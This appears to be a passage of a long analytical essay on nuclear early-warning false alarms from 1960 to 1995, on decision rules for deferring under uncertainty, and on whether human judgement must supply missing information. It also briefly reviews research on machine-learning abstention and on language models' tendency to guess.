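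Real procedures use narrower phrases than "insufficient data". USSTRATCOM's *Theater Event Systems (TES) Architecture and Operations* (2004) covers theatre warning, which alerts forces in one region to missiles that threaten them. When one station reports a launch, the Missile Warning Center polls the others by voice. A station can answer "concur" or "nothing to report", or give only the details on which it differs. A station that has issued a false report calls "cancel" three times, and equipment faults go into separate status reports. None of these phrases means that a station has a signal it cannot identify. The closest documented equivalents are the low-confidence assessment and the conference on a possible threat, both of which keep the question open while staff collect more data.

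### When deferring costs less than deciding

In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, gave a rule for when a machine should refuse to answer. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and *t* for a refusal, the machine should refuse whenever its most probable answer has a probability below 1 − *t*.

In nuclear warning, the two possible mistakes do not cost the same. Let *F* be the loss from a false launch, *M* the loss from a missed attack, *d* the loss from deferring and *p* the probability that an attack is under way. Each choice then has an expected loss:

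- launching: (1 − *p*) × *F*
- treating the signal as harmless: *p* × *M*
- deferring: *d*

Deferring beats treating the signal as harmless when *p* is above *d*/*M*, and it beats launching when *p* is below 1 − *d*/*F*. The machine should therefore defer when

*d*/*M* < *p* < 1 − *d*/*F*.

If, for illustration, *F* = 1,000 and *M* = 100, a false launch is ten times as bad as a missed attack.

| Loss from deferring, *d* | Treat as harmless if *p* is | Defer if *p* is | Launch if *p* is |
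|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 1% | 1% to 99.9% | above 99.9% |
| 20 | below 20% | 20% to 98% | above 98% |
| 50 | below 50% | 50% to 95% | above 95% |
| 91 or more | below about 91% | never | above about 91% |

The range for deferring disappears when the two limits meet, at *d* = *FM*/(*F* + *M*), which is about 90.9 here. Above that value, the machine has to choose whether to launch, and it launches if *p* is above *F*/(*F* + *M*), or about 91%.

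These limits depend on value judgements, which can't be made from sensor data alone. Someone who thought a missed attack ten times as bad as a false launch would swap the values of *F* and *M*, and a machine that had to choose between launching and holding would then launch whenever the probability of an attack was above about 9%. The rule can be used to calculate the limits from a set of losses, but not to decide who should choose those losses.

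The answer also depends on the action. Sending bomber crews to their aircraft by mistake does little harm, so suppose *F* is 1 for that decision and *M* is still 100. Acting is then better whenever *p* is above about 1%, and if the harm from deferring is also 1, the machine should never defer. The 4.5% warning in the earlier example is well above that threshold, but it doesn't settle whether to launch.

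### How a deadline removes the option

Waiting becomes more dangerous as the missiles approach, because warheads may destroy the land-based missiles, the command posts or the president before anyone has decided. This raises *d* in the rule.

In a crisis, about one in 46 confirmed warnings is false. With the illustrative losses, the expected loss from launching on such a warning is 1,000/46, or about 22, so the machine defers while *d* is below 22 and launches once *d* is higher. If a warning is 31% likely to be true, the machine defers until *d* reaches 31 and then treats the signal as harmless. In both cases, it stops answering "I cannot tell" and makes a decision without any new data. The option of deferring would disappear much sooner in a submarine attack than in an ICBM attack.

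Using a single value of *d* is a simplification, because waiting may do far more harm in a real attack than in a false alarm. Suppose instead that deferring causes a loss of *D* in a real attack and none otherwise. Its expected loss is then *p* × *D*, which is lower than that of launching when *p* is below *F*/(*F* + *D*). That limit is 99.9% for *D* = 1 and falls to the same 91% for *D* = 100, when waiting is as bad as missing the attack. For any *D* below 100, deferring is always better than dismissing the signal, so on these assumptions a deadline pushes the machine only towards launching.

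US practice with theatre missiles fits the rule. Flight times are short, so theatre commanders adopted what the 2011 instruction calls "assured" warning, which puts speed ahead of unambiguous reporting and accepts more false reports. A false report also does less harm there, because the warning mainly helps troops protect themselves. Short flight times and the lower harm both favour answering quickly, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed. In peacetime, an operator has to take two separate actions to release a report. During a crisis or war, a site commander may reduce this to one, which removes a brief chance to reconsider when time is shortest.

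Falcone and colleagues want to restore the president's option to defer through "decide-under-attack", a proposal by James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD. The president could order a delayed strike and cancel it if the warning proved false. Unless he cancelled it, the forces would carry it out even if he died or lost contact with them. This would make waiting less dangerous. They also cite simulations by MIT researchers in which hundreds of silo-based missiles would probably survive a first strike. If those simulations are right, *d* is lower than Cold War planners assumed.

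The proposal's weak point is the link that carries the cancellation. Falcone and colleagues concede that an enemy might fake an attack convincingly on several systems, wait for the order and then disrupt communications. They answer that other means of communication would still be available, since there would have been no real attack to destroy them. That is plausible, but the plan still treats lost contact as a reason to proceed, even though contact can be lost for harmless reasons.

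Turner expected missile defence to help in a similar way. A country that can shoot down incoming missiles has another way to respond, so it can demand more evidence before it takes the most serious step.

### Causes missing from the list

Chow's rule works only if *p* is about right. A computer calculates *p* by comparing the causes its designers gave it, and it can assign a very high probability to the best of them even when the true cause is not on the list.

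Suppose the list has two entries, an attack with a prior probability of 1% and a natural event with 99%. An attack would certainly produce the signal that the computer has received, while the natural event would produce it once in 10,000 times. The probability of an attack is then

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001), or about 99%.

With *d* at 20, the machine launches. If we add a computer fault that would produce exactly the same signal, with a prior probability of 1% taken from the natural event's share, the probability of an attack falls to about 50%, and the machine should defer. The arithmetic was correct both times, but the first calculation left out the fault, and nothing in the signal could have revealed the omission.

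In this example, even a fault with a prior probability of little more than 1 in 10,000 is enough to bring the result below 98% and make the machine defer. NORAD's records of such faults were far too limited to establish a probability that small.

Early warning systems have raised false alarms from causes their designers had not allowed for. In 1960, a radar in Greenland generated a false warning from echoes off the moon, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes another false alarm, raised by new Soviet satellites in 1983. Engineers can account for each cause once they know about it, but after the chip failure of June 1980, NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* reports that Defense Secretary Harold Brown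 warned President Jimmy Carter that "another, unrelated malfunction" might someday cause another false alert.

Machine learning can make the problem worse because an ordinary classifier divides all its confidence among the categories in its training data, so it has to put a new kind of object into one of the old categories. Falcone and colleagues note that real missile launches are too rare to train a warning system, so engineers would have to use simulations based on intelligence about foreign weapons. A system trained too closely on Russian and Chinese missiles might then misclassify a new North Korean one.

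Designers can add a category for unknown causes, but they have to choose its prior probability and decide how likely an unknown cause would be to produce data that looks like an attack. If they set these values too low, the machine will seldom abstain when it should, and if they set them too high, it will also abstain during a real attack.

### Abstention in machine learning

Machine learning researchers call this approach selective prediction. The system answers only if its confidence passes a threshold, and researchers measure its coverage (the share of cases it answers) and its error rate on those cases. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv used labelled images to set the threshold. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, they guaranteed an error rate of at most 2%, with 99.9% probability, while the system still answered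 almost 60% of cases. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the system's five best guesses.

The guarantee from selective prediction assumes that new cases resemble the ones used to set the limit. For missile warning, engineers have plenty of data on harmless events and test launches but none on a nuclear attack. They could use selective prediction to control how often the system misjudges routine events, but they would have no comparable guarantee for an attack, especially one planned to look unfamiliar.

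A machine deciding whether to pass a case to a person should also account for how well that person is likely to judge it. A model that relies only on its own confidence may hand over cases that the person finds just as hard. In *Predict Responsibly* (2018), David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel trained a model together with a simulated decision-maker, so that it learned to hand over the cases on which the decision-maker was likely to do better. The combined system became more accurate and less biased, even with some decision-makers who were inconsistent or biased.

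In Chow's rule, *d* should include the person's likely mistakes as well as the harm from the delay. To estimate those mistakes, engineers need a record of human decisions in similar cases where the truth is known. American warning officers have dismissed thousands of harmless events and have never faced a real attack. A model trained on their record could estimate how reliably they recognise a false warning, but not how reliably they would recognise a true one.

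Language models can say that information is missing, but they often answer anyway. Polina Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 of them in *AbstentionBench* (2025) on 20 sets of questions, including questions with unknown answers, missing details or false premises. Additional training in step-by-step reasoning made the models 24% worse at abstaining on average. A carefully written instruction helped but did not solve the problem. The models dated from early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. This matters for the crisis simulations in which researchers now use such models, because the information in a crisis is never complete.

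Adam Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame on the way developers score their models, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model gets the best score by always guessing. They propose choosing a confidence level *t*, telling the model what it is, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. At a level of 90%, a mistake costs nine points. A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns, on average,

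*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. This is Chow's rule turned into a marking scheme.

Warning operators have faced a similar incentive. Under USSTRATCOM's 2004 directive, an operator who fails to report a launch that meets the criteria causes a "mission failure". Releasing a false report is also an error, but the remedy is to send a cancellation. Neither definition allows for an operator who holds back an ambiguous signal and tells the others that he cannot interpret it.

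## What people added when the warning was false

Several times, warning systems have reported an attack that was not happening, and each time people recognised the mistake before anyone fired. The best-known cases are a radar alarm in Greenland in 1960, two computer alarms at NORAD in 1979 and 1980, a Soviet satellite alarm in 1983, and a Russian alert in 1995 over a research rocket from Norway. The two NORAD cases are documented in secret memoranda written within days or weeks, but some of the most famous details of the others come from stories told years later. The sources for a list of false alarms compiled for the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation disagreed on details, and in those cases the list follows *The Limits of Safety*, a history of US nuclear accidents by the political scientist Scott Sagan.

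### Thule, October 1960

On 5 October 1960, a new radar at Thule in Greenland signaled to NORAD that a large Soviet missile attack was on its way. The radar had detected the rising moon. A radar finds an object's distance by timing the echo of a pulse. An echo from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds to return, and by then a radar built to track missiles has sent many more pulses. If the computer matches the echo to one of those later pulses, it will calculate far too short a distance.

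The computer could not check the radar against a second kind of sensor, because the United States did not deploy its infrared warning satellites until about a decade later. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) notes that accounts differ about what happened next. In some, the officers calmly checked the system and saw that the warning was false, and in others there was "a sense of panic" first. Scientists had a reliable fix within a few weeks.

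Wright also wrote that the radar's signals indicated an attack with a certainty of 99.9%, but he gave no source for the number. Two years earlier, Eric Schlosser had written in *Command and Control* that NORAD's display showed a threat level from 1 to 5, and that level 5 meant a computer warning was 99.9% certain. The figure may therefore have been the official meaning of the highest alarm level, rather than something the computer calculated from that day's echoes. No 1960 document containing the figure appears to be public. It could not have been based on experience, because the radar had only just entered service and nobody had a record showing that one such warning in 1,000 would be false.

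The story about Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, is much older. It may have first appeared in print in 1961, about thirteen months after the alarm, in an English-language article in the Hungarian-American newspaper Amerikai Magyar Szó. In this version, Roy Slemon, the Canadian air marshal in charge of NORAD that day, asked where Khrushchev was. An officer answered that he was in New York, and it seemed inconceivable that the Soviet Union would attack while he was there.

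Khrushchev really was in New York, for a meeting of the United Nations. But the article gives no source for the conversation, and its writer was using the story to make a point about civil defence. He argued that an attack would have seemed more credible if Khrushchev had been working from a blast shelter. That is probably true, but the echoes would still have come from the moon, which is a reason for caution about using a leader's whereabouts as evidence.

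Later versions are more dramatic. In one, which Det danske Fredsakademi's *Alice in Wonderland* reproduces from a book on atomic war, crews fuel missiles and officers have their fingers "on buttons" for twenty minutes. It misnames the radar White Alice, which was a communications network in Alaska, and puts the moon about 40,000 nautical miles too far away. The National Security Archive, relying on a Pentagon-sponsored history from 1975, reports only that people quickly realized the warning was false.

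### NORAD, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD and the other command posts showed a mass Soviet attack, involving 1,400 missiles according to a later National Security Archive posting. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter in a top-secret memorandum. The memorandum is attached to a covering note in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) by William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski.

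According to Brown, a simulated attack meant for testing had entered the live warning display. NORAD's staff could not tell at once that it was false, so they began the procedures for a mass raid. A senior duty officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. But in less than 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had used direct feeds from the sensors to spot anomalies that could not occur in a real mass attack. NORAD's staff began to find inconsistencies after about a minute. The satellites and their links were working normally and showed no launches. The radars were also working and had detected no submarine-launched missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 approaching. The conference judged the attack false in less than six minutes.

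Brown wrote within two weeks and had access to everyone involved, but he had a reason to reassure the president, and he concluded that the events gave "considerable reassurance". Later writers contradict his statement to Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that nobody raised the alert level of any US nuclear force. Wright (2015) wrote in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that bomber crews went to their planes, and Kimball (2019), who heads the Arms Control Association, wrote that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown's version seems more reliable, since he was writing secretly to a president who could check. He did admit that air-defence fighters had taken off, along with the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard.

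NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation "was inexplicably transferred into the regular warning display". The National Security Archive calls the usual explanation, that somebody loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the precise failure.

Brown told Carter that such an incident could not recur, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. This safeguard depended on people following the rule. NORAD made a firmer fix in September 1980, when it began using a separate test centre with no electrical connection to the complex inside Cheyenne Mountain, according to Hart and Goldwater.

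### The telephone call to Brzezinski

The best-known story about the 1979 alarm is probably the least reliable. Robert Gates, who had worked on Carter's National Security Council staff, heard it from Brzezinski and retold it in his 1996 memoir. In his account, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that about 250 Soviet missiles had been launched, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing.

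In 2012, the National Security Archive dated this call to 9 November 1979, but the time of day does not fit. NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), a summary of a news report, places that alarm in the morning, and Sagan puts its start at 8:50 a.m. In a 2013 interview, Brzezinski gave the date as 19 November 1979, according to WTXL's *Nuclear false alarm in 1979 could have led to catastrophe*. Kimball places the call on 3 June 1980, which fits better because the June alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington and the false displays included the numbers 2,020 and 220.

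Odom's notes, which became public later, make the June date doubtful too. A National Security Archive headline quotes his note to Brzezinski about the Pentagon's conference on 3 June: "I Monitored the Call Last Night – Eerie". That would have been an odd thing to write to a man he had telephoned three times the same night.

Odom certainly received one night call. At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon brought him into a conference because one of three West Coast radars had indicated, "with high confidence", that a submarine-launched missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. He described the call the same day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), telling Brzezinski that the duty officers had considered bringing him, Brown and General Jones into a higher-level call. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) adds that the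 experience made Odom wonder how to use the four or five minutes that remained. Brzezinski may have combined Odom's experience with a later alarm, but this is a guess.

Newspapers reported in November 1979 that nobody had told top US officials about the alarm. The notes to Odom's *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert* quote a message in which Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, complained about this to Carter. The National Security Archive thought in 2012 that officials had misled the press to hide Brzezinski's call. If there was no call on the day of the alarm, the newspapers may have been right.

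Even in Gates's version, Brzezinski did not doubt the warning. He asked for confirmation of the launch and its targets, was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and told Odom to make sure that SAC was launching its planes. News from the other warning systems stopped him.

### NORAD, June 1980

The faulty chip of June 1980 caused three incidents. On 28 May, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the display at the alternate Pentagon centre showed 9,000 about as briefly. The staff recognised an anomaly and took no action. The alarm of 3 June lasted much longer. The table follows Brown's memorandum to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). Where the memorandum leaves out the types of missile, the table takes them from Hart and Goldwater.

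| Minutes after the first false display | Events on 3 June |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine missiles, then 200 |
| Less than 2 | SAC orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles, and soon afterwards 220 land-based missiles that have supposedly landed already |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
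| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

Air Force staff gave Hart and Goldwater a third reason for disbelieving the data, besides the silent sensors and the disagreement between command posts. The numbers did not follow any logical sequence a launch would produce. The people reading a report that 220 missiles had already hit the country could also check for themselves whether it was true.

All the command posts reached this conclusion within minutes, according to the senators, yet the incident lasted for more than half an hour. NORAD's chronology, drawn up that July, shows that the command judged the information false about 15 minutes after the first display. About nine minutes later, the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater explained that the conference was meant to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference also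 starts protective measures automatically, so the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. The officers seem to have known the warning was false well before their procedures allowed them to act on that knowledge.

On 6 June, NORAD was running the equipment as it had been on 3 June to try to reproduce the error, and the error recurred. SAC's display showed 2,000 land-based missiles. NORAD immediately said it had no confidence in the data, but SAC had again ordered crews to start their engines, and it took 17 minutes to end the alert. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), Odom's White House report to Brzezinski that day, described the information as almost identical to that of 3 June. Engineers had added software after the first alarm to catch a repeat, but it did not immediately identify the error.

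SAC's practice was to start engines as a precaution even when it knew the data were ambiguous, so its order was not necessarily a mistake. Hart and Goldwater were more worried by the "air of confusion" after the crews decided that the data were false. They asked whether the same crews could have dealt with a real attack if it had followed a series of erroneous numbers.

### How NORAD repaired the fault

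The filler messages with which NORAD tested its lines had the format of a real attack report. A working link was therefore always transmitting a report of an attack by zero missiles, and a single wrong digit was enough to turn it into a report of 2 or 200. (The random 2s do not obviously explain the 9,000 missiles on 28 May, or the 6 that the Pentagon's display showed on 6 June.)

After the alarms, NORAD replaced the filler with a message that reported only the state of the link and had no field for missiles. A wrong digit in the new message could make a working link look faulty, but could not by itself produce a false attack warning. Because outgoing messages now rarely contained a missile count, any that did would set off an alert in NORAD's own command post.

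Brown listed three causes in a further memorandum that August, the Department of Defense's *False Alerts* (1980): the failed circuit, software that could not detect enough errors, and the lack of a display showing what NORAD was sending. He thought that correcting any one of them before 3 June would have prevented the alerts or ended them sooner. Without the display, the people best qualified to judge the data wrongly assumed that the other command posts were seeing what they saw.

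Part of the software problem was that computers removed the simple error checks from a message and added new ones as it passed through the system. If a fault corrupted the data between those two steps, the new check would match the corrupted message and the receiver would accept it. NORAD first arranged for the original checks to stay with the message throughout, but Brown warned that they could still miss a burst of several errors. He decided to wait another three months for a stronger method, the cyclic redundancy code. The sender in effect divides the whole message by a fixed number and attaches the remainder. The receiver repeats the division and rejects the message if the remainders differ, as they nearly always will after a burst of errors.

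This was a cautious choice, because nobody had found out why the circuit failed. Brown wrote that the system had 552 generally similar circuit boards, which engineers could not quickly redesign and replace. They had to design the messages and checks assuming that another board would fail.

SAC also changed its rules. Until June 1980, its duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber force on any indication of an attack. After that, under most conditions, he had to compare NORAD's message with the data that came directly from the sensors. The same comparison had given the crews their main reason to disbelieve the alarm.

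### Serpukhov-15, September 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, the computer at Serpukhov-15, a Soviet satellite control centre near Moscow, reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then reported four more. Oko, the new satellite system that monitored the American missile fields, had misidentified sunlight on high clouds as the flames of rocket motors. Soviet radars could not yet confirm or refute the report, because missiles from the United States would have taken some minutes to rise above the radars' horizon.

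The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. Almost everything known about his reasons comes from interviews he gave after the incident became public in the 1990s. He had not filled in the duty log during the alarm, and by his own account his superiors later reprimanded him for it.

Petrov's accounts agree on his main argument, that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He had been trained to expect a massive attack. He also distrusted the satellites because they were new, and he mentioned that the radars had found nothing. But he described his state of mind in different ways. He told *The Washington Post* in 1999 that he had a funny feeling in his gut, and that he made a decision and kept to it. In 2013 he told the BBC that when the siren went off, "I just sat there for a few seconds", according to a press article in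 the files of the National Security Archive. He also said in that interview that he had never been sure the alarm was false and put the odds at about even.

If the odds of a real attack were even, the most accurate report would have been that Petrov could not tell, but he reported a malfunction. This spared his superiors a decision based on one unconfirmed sensor, but in a real attack they would have lost some of the few minutes they had. He told the BBC that he realised he had been right only 23 minutes later, when nothing had happened.

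People also disagree about how much depended on Petrov. In some accounts, he disobeyed orders and prevented a nuclear war. He said that no rule limited how long an officer could think before reporting a strike. Russia's mission to the United Nations argued in 2006 that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would have considered using nuclear weapons on data from a single system. That is an official's account of how the system was supposed to work, and no one can test what Soviet leaders would have done if Serpukhov-15 had confirmed the warning. The public evidence supports only the claim that Petrov's report kept a false warning from going further up the chain of command as a genuine one.

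Engineers later reduced the risk of the same error by checking the satellites' reports against a geostationary satellite, which stays above one point on the equator and so sees the clouds from a different angle.

### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

In the last of the five cases, the sensors correctly detected a rocket launch. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage Black Brant XII from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators saw a large rocket climbing quickly from the direction of the Norwegian Sea, where American submarines might operate. On radar, its early flight looked much like that of a submarine-launched missile.

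Norway had notified Russia and other countries of the launch weeks earlier. The notice had not reached the radar crews, so the crews had to keep tracking the rocket until they could see that it was heading north, away from Russia. Russian nuclear forces were on a raised level of alert for about eight minutes. The rocket came down near Svalbard 24 minutes after launch, as planned. Officials later revised the notification procedures.

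The next day, President Boris Yeltsin announced that he had, for the first time, used his nuclear briefcase, the portable terminal through which he would have given orders. How close Russia came to using its weapons is disputed. The Council for a Livable World, an American arms-control group, published one of the more dramatic accounts in 2012. In it, aides woke Yeltsin in the middle of the night and told him that the United States had fired a nuclear missile, and he prevented a war by questioning his commanders' recommendation to retaliate.

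At least one detail of that version is wrong, because the rocket took off after nine in the morning, Moscow time. There appears to be no public record of a recommendation to retaliate. Activating the briefcase connected the president to his commanders so that they could consult, which is its purpose when an unidentified missile appears. Yeltsin may also have had a reason to dramatise the event, since his army was doing badly in Chechnya and he wanted to appear in control.

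On the other hand, the Russian alarm went higher than any of the American ones described here. Neither NORAD alarm led to a missile attack conference, the stage that would have brought in the president. If Yeltsin's announcement was accurate, the Russian alarm reached the one person who could have ordered a launch, and did so while the rocket was still in the air, which is serious even without the commanders' advice.

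### What kinds of information people supplied

In these cases people drew on the political context, data from another source, what they knew about the machine's faults, and their sense of what a real attack would look like. The evidence that they used each of these varies a good deal between alarms.

| Alarm | Data from another source | Political context | Knowledge of the machine's faults | Sense of a real attack |
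|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Accounts differ | Khrushchev in New York, in a story printed a year later | No good evidence | No good evidence |
| 1979 | Working satellites and radars showed nothing | Low tension, as Wright suggested in 2015 | No good evidence | Anomalies, which Brown did not describe in full |
| 1980 | Working satellites and radars showed nothing | No good evidence | The repeat on 6 June was familiar | Numbers in no logical sequence |
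| 1983 | No radar confirmation, according to Petrov | High tension, which favoured believing the alarm | New satellites, according to Petrov | Only five missiles, according to Petrov |
| 1995 | Further tracking showed the rocket's direction | Perhaps, but undocumented | No good evidence | Perhaps, but undocumented |

The evidence is by far the strongest that people added data from another source. This data was decisive in both NORAD cases, where Brown and the senators could question the officers soon afterwards. Using it also required the least of the people involved, who had to look at a second display and believe it. In 1983 the other source was radar, which could not help for the first minutes because it would have shown nothing whether the missiles were real or not.

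There is much less evidence that political context helped, and context can mislead. On 1 September 1983, less than four weeks before Petrov's alarm, a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and relations with the United States were very bad. Petrov had to set aside this political situation, which gave him more reason to believe the satellites.

Knowing about a machine's faults makes it easier to dismiss its warnings, whether they are false or true. In June 1980, Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause "a real alarm to be ignored". SAC avoided that danger on 6 June by starting the engines anyway.

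None of these officers had ever seen a real attack, so their expectations of one came from training and war plans. Those expectations helped with the broken chip because its random digits did not resemble a plan, and they helped Petrov because he expected hundreds of missiles. An enemy who knew this could have begun with five missiles. The expectations were least useful at first in November 1979, when the false data came from a scenario written to imitate a Soviet attack. NORAD's staff could not reject the data on sight and had to find out what the satellites and radars were detecting.

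## The argument that a human must supply the missing information

Because people caught these false alarms, many writers conclude that nuclear forces will always need a person in the loop. An analysis from the Irregular Warfare Center, a US Defense Department body, calls this the consistent lesson of four decades of arms-control scholarship on Petrov's alarm. As an argument about information, it needs four premises:

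1. In the cases that matter, the data will be incomplete in ways the designers did not foresee.
2. What is missing is context, such as the adversary's intentions, the political situation and the machine's own faults.
3. A person can obtain this context and weigh it in time.
4. A person will do so better than any rule written beforehand.

Someone can accept part of this argument and reject the rest. For example, designers may always overlook something, but an officer with only four minutes may still be unable to make up for it.

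### Gaps the designers did not foresee

Seven months before the moon set off the alarm at Thule, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider described in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) what people would do in a close partnership with computers. He wrote that computers of that time followed procedures in which "all the alternatives must be foreseen in advance". People would "fill in the gaps" when the computer had no routine for the circumstances. They would also handle very unlikely situations, which he thought was already one of an operator's most important jobs, because many small probabilities can add up to a large one. For instance, if a warning system has 1,000 unforeseen causes of error, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in a year, the chance that at least one occurs is about 9.5%.

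Licklider expected a computer to stop when it met an unforeseen case and wait for somebody to extend the program. The system at Thule met such a case and instead reported an attack. A person can supply missing information only after noticing that it is missing, and a computer usually gives no sign that it has gone beyond its limits, as the computer scientist Alan Borning pointed out a generation later.

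Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, traced the problem to the specification, the written description of what a system should do in every circumstance. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a program meets its specification, but such a proof would not have helped in 1960, because nobody had thought of the moon when writing the specification. Testing has a similar limit, since designers test for the circumstances they anticipate. Routine operation reveals some of the circumstances they missed, and it revealed the problem with the moon within days. But it cannot show how the system would behave in a severe crisis, and nobody would create a series of severe crises to test it.

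Even safeguards can introduce new gaps. The first space shuttle had four main computers running identical software and a fifth running a different system. This redundancy was meant to make the shuttle reliable, but it also introduced a fault. According to Borning, a correction to an earlier timing error left a 1 in 67 chance that the computers would be out of step when switched on, and this delayed the launch.

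The first premise is therefore well supported, although designers could have foreseen some of the gaps in the known alarms. Borning called it a "grave oversight" that NORAD sent critical messages in 1980 without standard error checks. Norway had announced its 1995 launch weeks ahead. Better engineering would have closed the first gap, and better paperwork the second. Borning claims that no amount of improvement will close every gap, which is hard to dispute, but nobody can say how often the remaining ones will matter.

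### Faults, politics and intentions

In the best-documented alarms, officers lacked information about faults in the warning system. Herbert Lin, who studies security and technology, thinks they had to look beyond the sensors to find it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), he argues that an AI combining all the early-warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the NORAD alarm of November 1979 for a real attack, because a realistic exercise imitates everything the sensors would report in one.

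Brown's memorandum to Carter suggests that a human did not have to supply the missing information. The officers rejected the alarm by comparing it with sensor data that one computer lacked but that had reached them by a different route within the warning system. A program connected to those direct feeds could have made the same comparison, but neither a program nor a person could have made it with only NORAD's processed output.

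Political context, by contrast, does have to come from outside the sensors. According to an article in War on the Rocks, NORAD assesses satellite and radar data in light of current intelligence about the wider strategic situation. In the earlier example, this context raised the chance that a confirmed warning was true from 31% to 98%. But such context can just as easily make a false warning more convincing.

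Borning retells a case from Paul Bracken's history of nuclear command. On the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, the US military headquarters in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey. Other reports described 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that all this might set off NATO's war plan, which then consisted of one all-out nuclear strike against the Soviet Union. The jets were a flock of swans, the fighters were escorting the Syrian president, the bomber had broken down, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. The officers had plenty of context, and it made four unrelated events look like a Soviet move.

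Information about an adversary's intentions is even harder to supply, since neither a sensor nor an officer can observe them. Petrov inferred from the number of missiles that nobody meant to start a war. His guess was reasonable, but a person can only guess at intentions unless intelligence is very good.

### What a person can find out in minutes

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, doubted that people could correct fast machines in time. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) points out that a car may hit a wall before its driver reacts to what he sees. Wiener thought that even if people can eventually understand any machine, they may do so too late to correct it.

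He also saw that the power to stop a machine is useless to someone who doesn't know when to use it. He compared this to ataxia, a disorder in which a patient's muscles may be healthy but send back no sensation of where the limbs are, so the patient cannot stand. A commander may likewise have full authority over a warning system but lack the information needed to use that authority.

Whether a person has time to supply the missing information depends on what they have to find out. In 1979, officers at SAC and the Pentagon needed less than a minute to compare the display with the direct feeds. Radar confirmation takes several minutes more, and there may not be time for it in a submarine attack. Finding out whether a foreign leader has ordered an attack may take longer than any missile's flight.

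A speaker in Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026) said that faster computers could leave people more time to think. The speaker assumed that leaders decide better when they have longer, but added that more people expect AI to make matters worse, because algorithms make mistakes. Borning worried about the loss of independent checks. In the 1980s, engineers were already building "data fusion" systems, which merge reports from many sensors into one picture because people could no longer do it by hand. As the amount of data grows and the time available shrinks, people have less chance to check the result.

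Lin describes the extreme case, in which software handles everything from the first satellite signal to a confident recommendation, and the only person involved is the national leader. This satisfies the definition of a human in the loop, but the leader knows only what the software has reported. The third premise can hold only for someone who has a separate source of information and a question that source can answer within minutes.

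### Whether a person does better than a written rule

In *Salvific User Error* (Survival, 2026), Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, defends human judgement partly because it departs from the rules. He argues that people prevented nuclear war when common sense led them to deviate from their instructions. He thinks AI lacks the understanding of cause and effect that a new situation demands. This account of his article relies on a summary and long translated passages published by the Russian-language outlet RTVI.

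Petrov is one of Orlando's chief examples. Orlando says that procedure required Petrov to report the launches to superiors who would almost certainly have ordered retaliation, and that Petrov took no action. But Petrov did report the alarm, as a malfunction, and nobody can know what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

The known alarms are also a selected sample. If somebody had wrongly launched, there might be nobody left to study the case, so anyone still able to study the record would see no mistakes, however unreliable people were. Alarms that software filtered out are rarely reported either. Even without this selection, five alarms are too few to show reliably how often people get it right. If people wrongly acted on 45% of such alarms, they would still get five in a row right about one time in 20. For all 147 conferences on possible threats that US command posts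 held in 1979 and early 1980, an error rate of 2% would give the same chance of a perfect record, but most of those conferences never came near a decision to launch.

Defenders can reply that the cases still show how people recognise an error. Brown's memoranda describe what the officers compared and how long it took, and the fact that the alarms ended well doesn't make that description less accurate. This is a good reply, because engineers can use the description to decide which displays and telephone lines to provide, but the error rate is still unknown.

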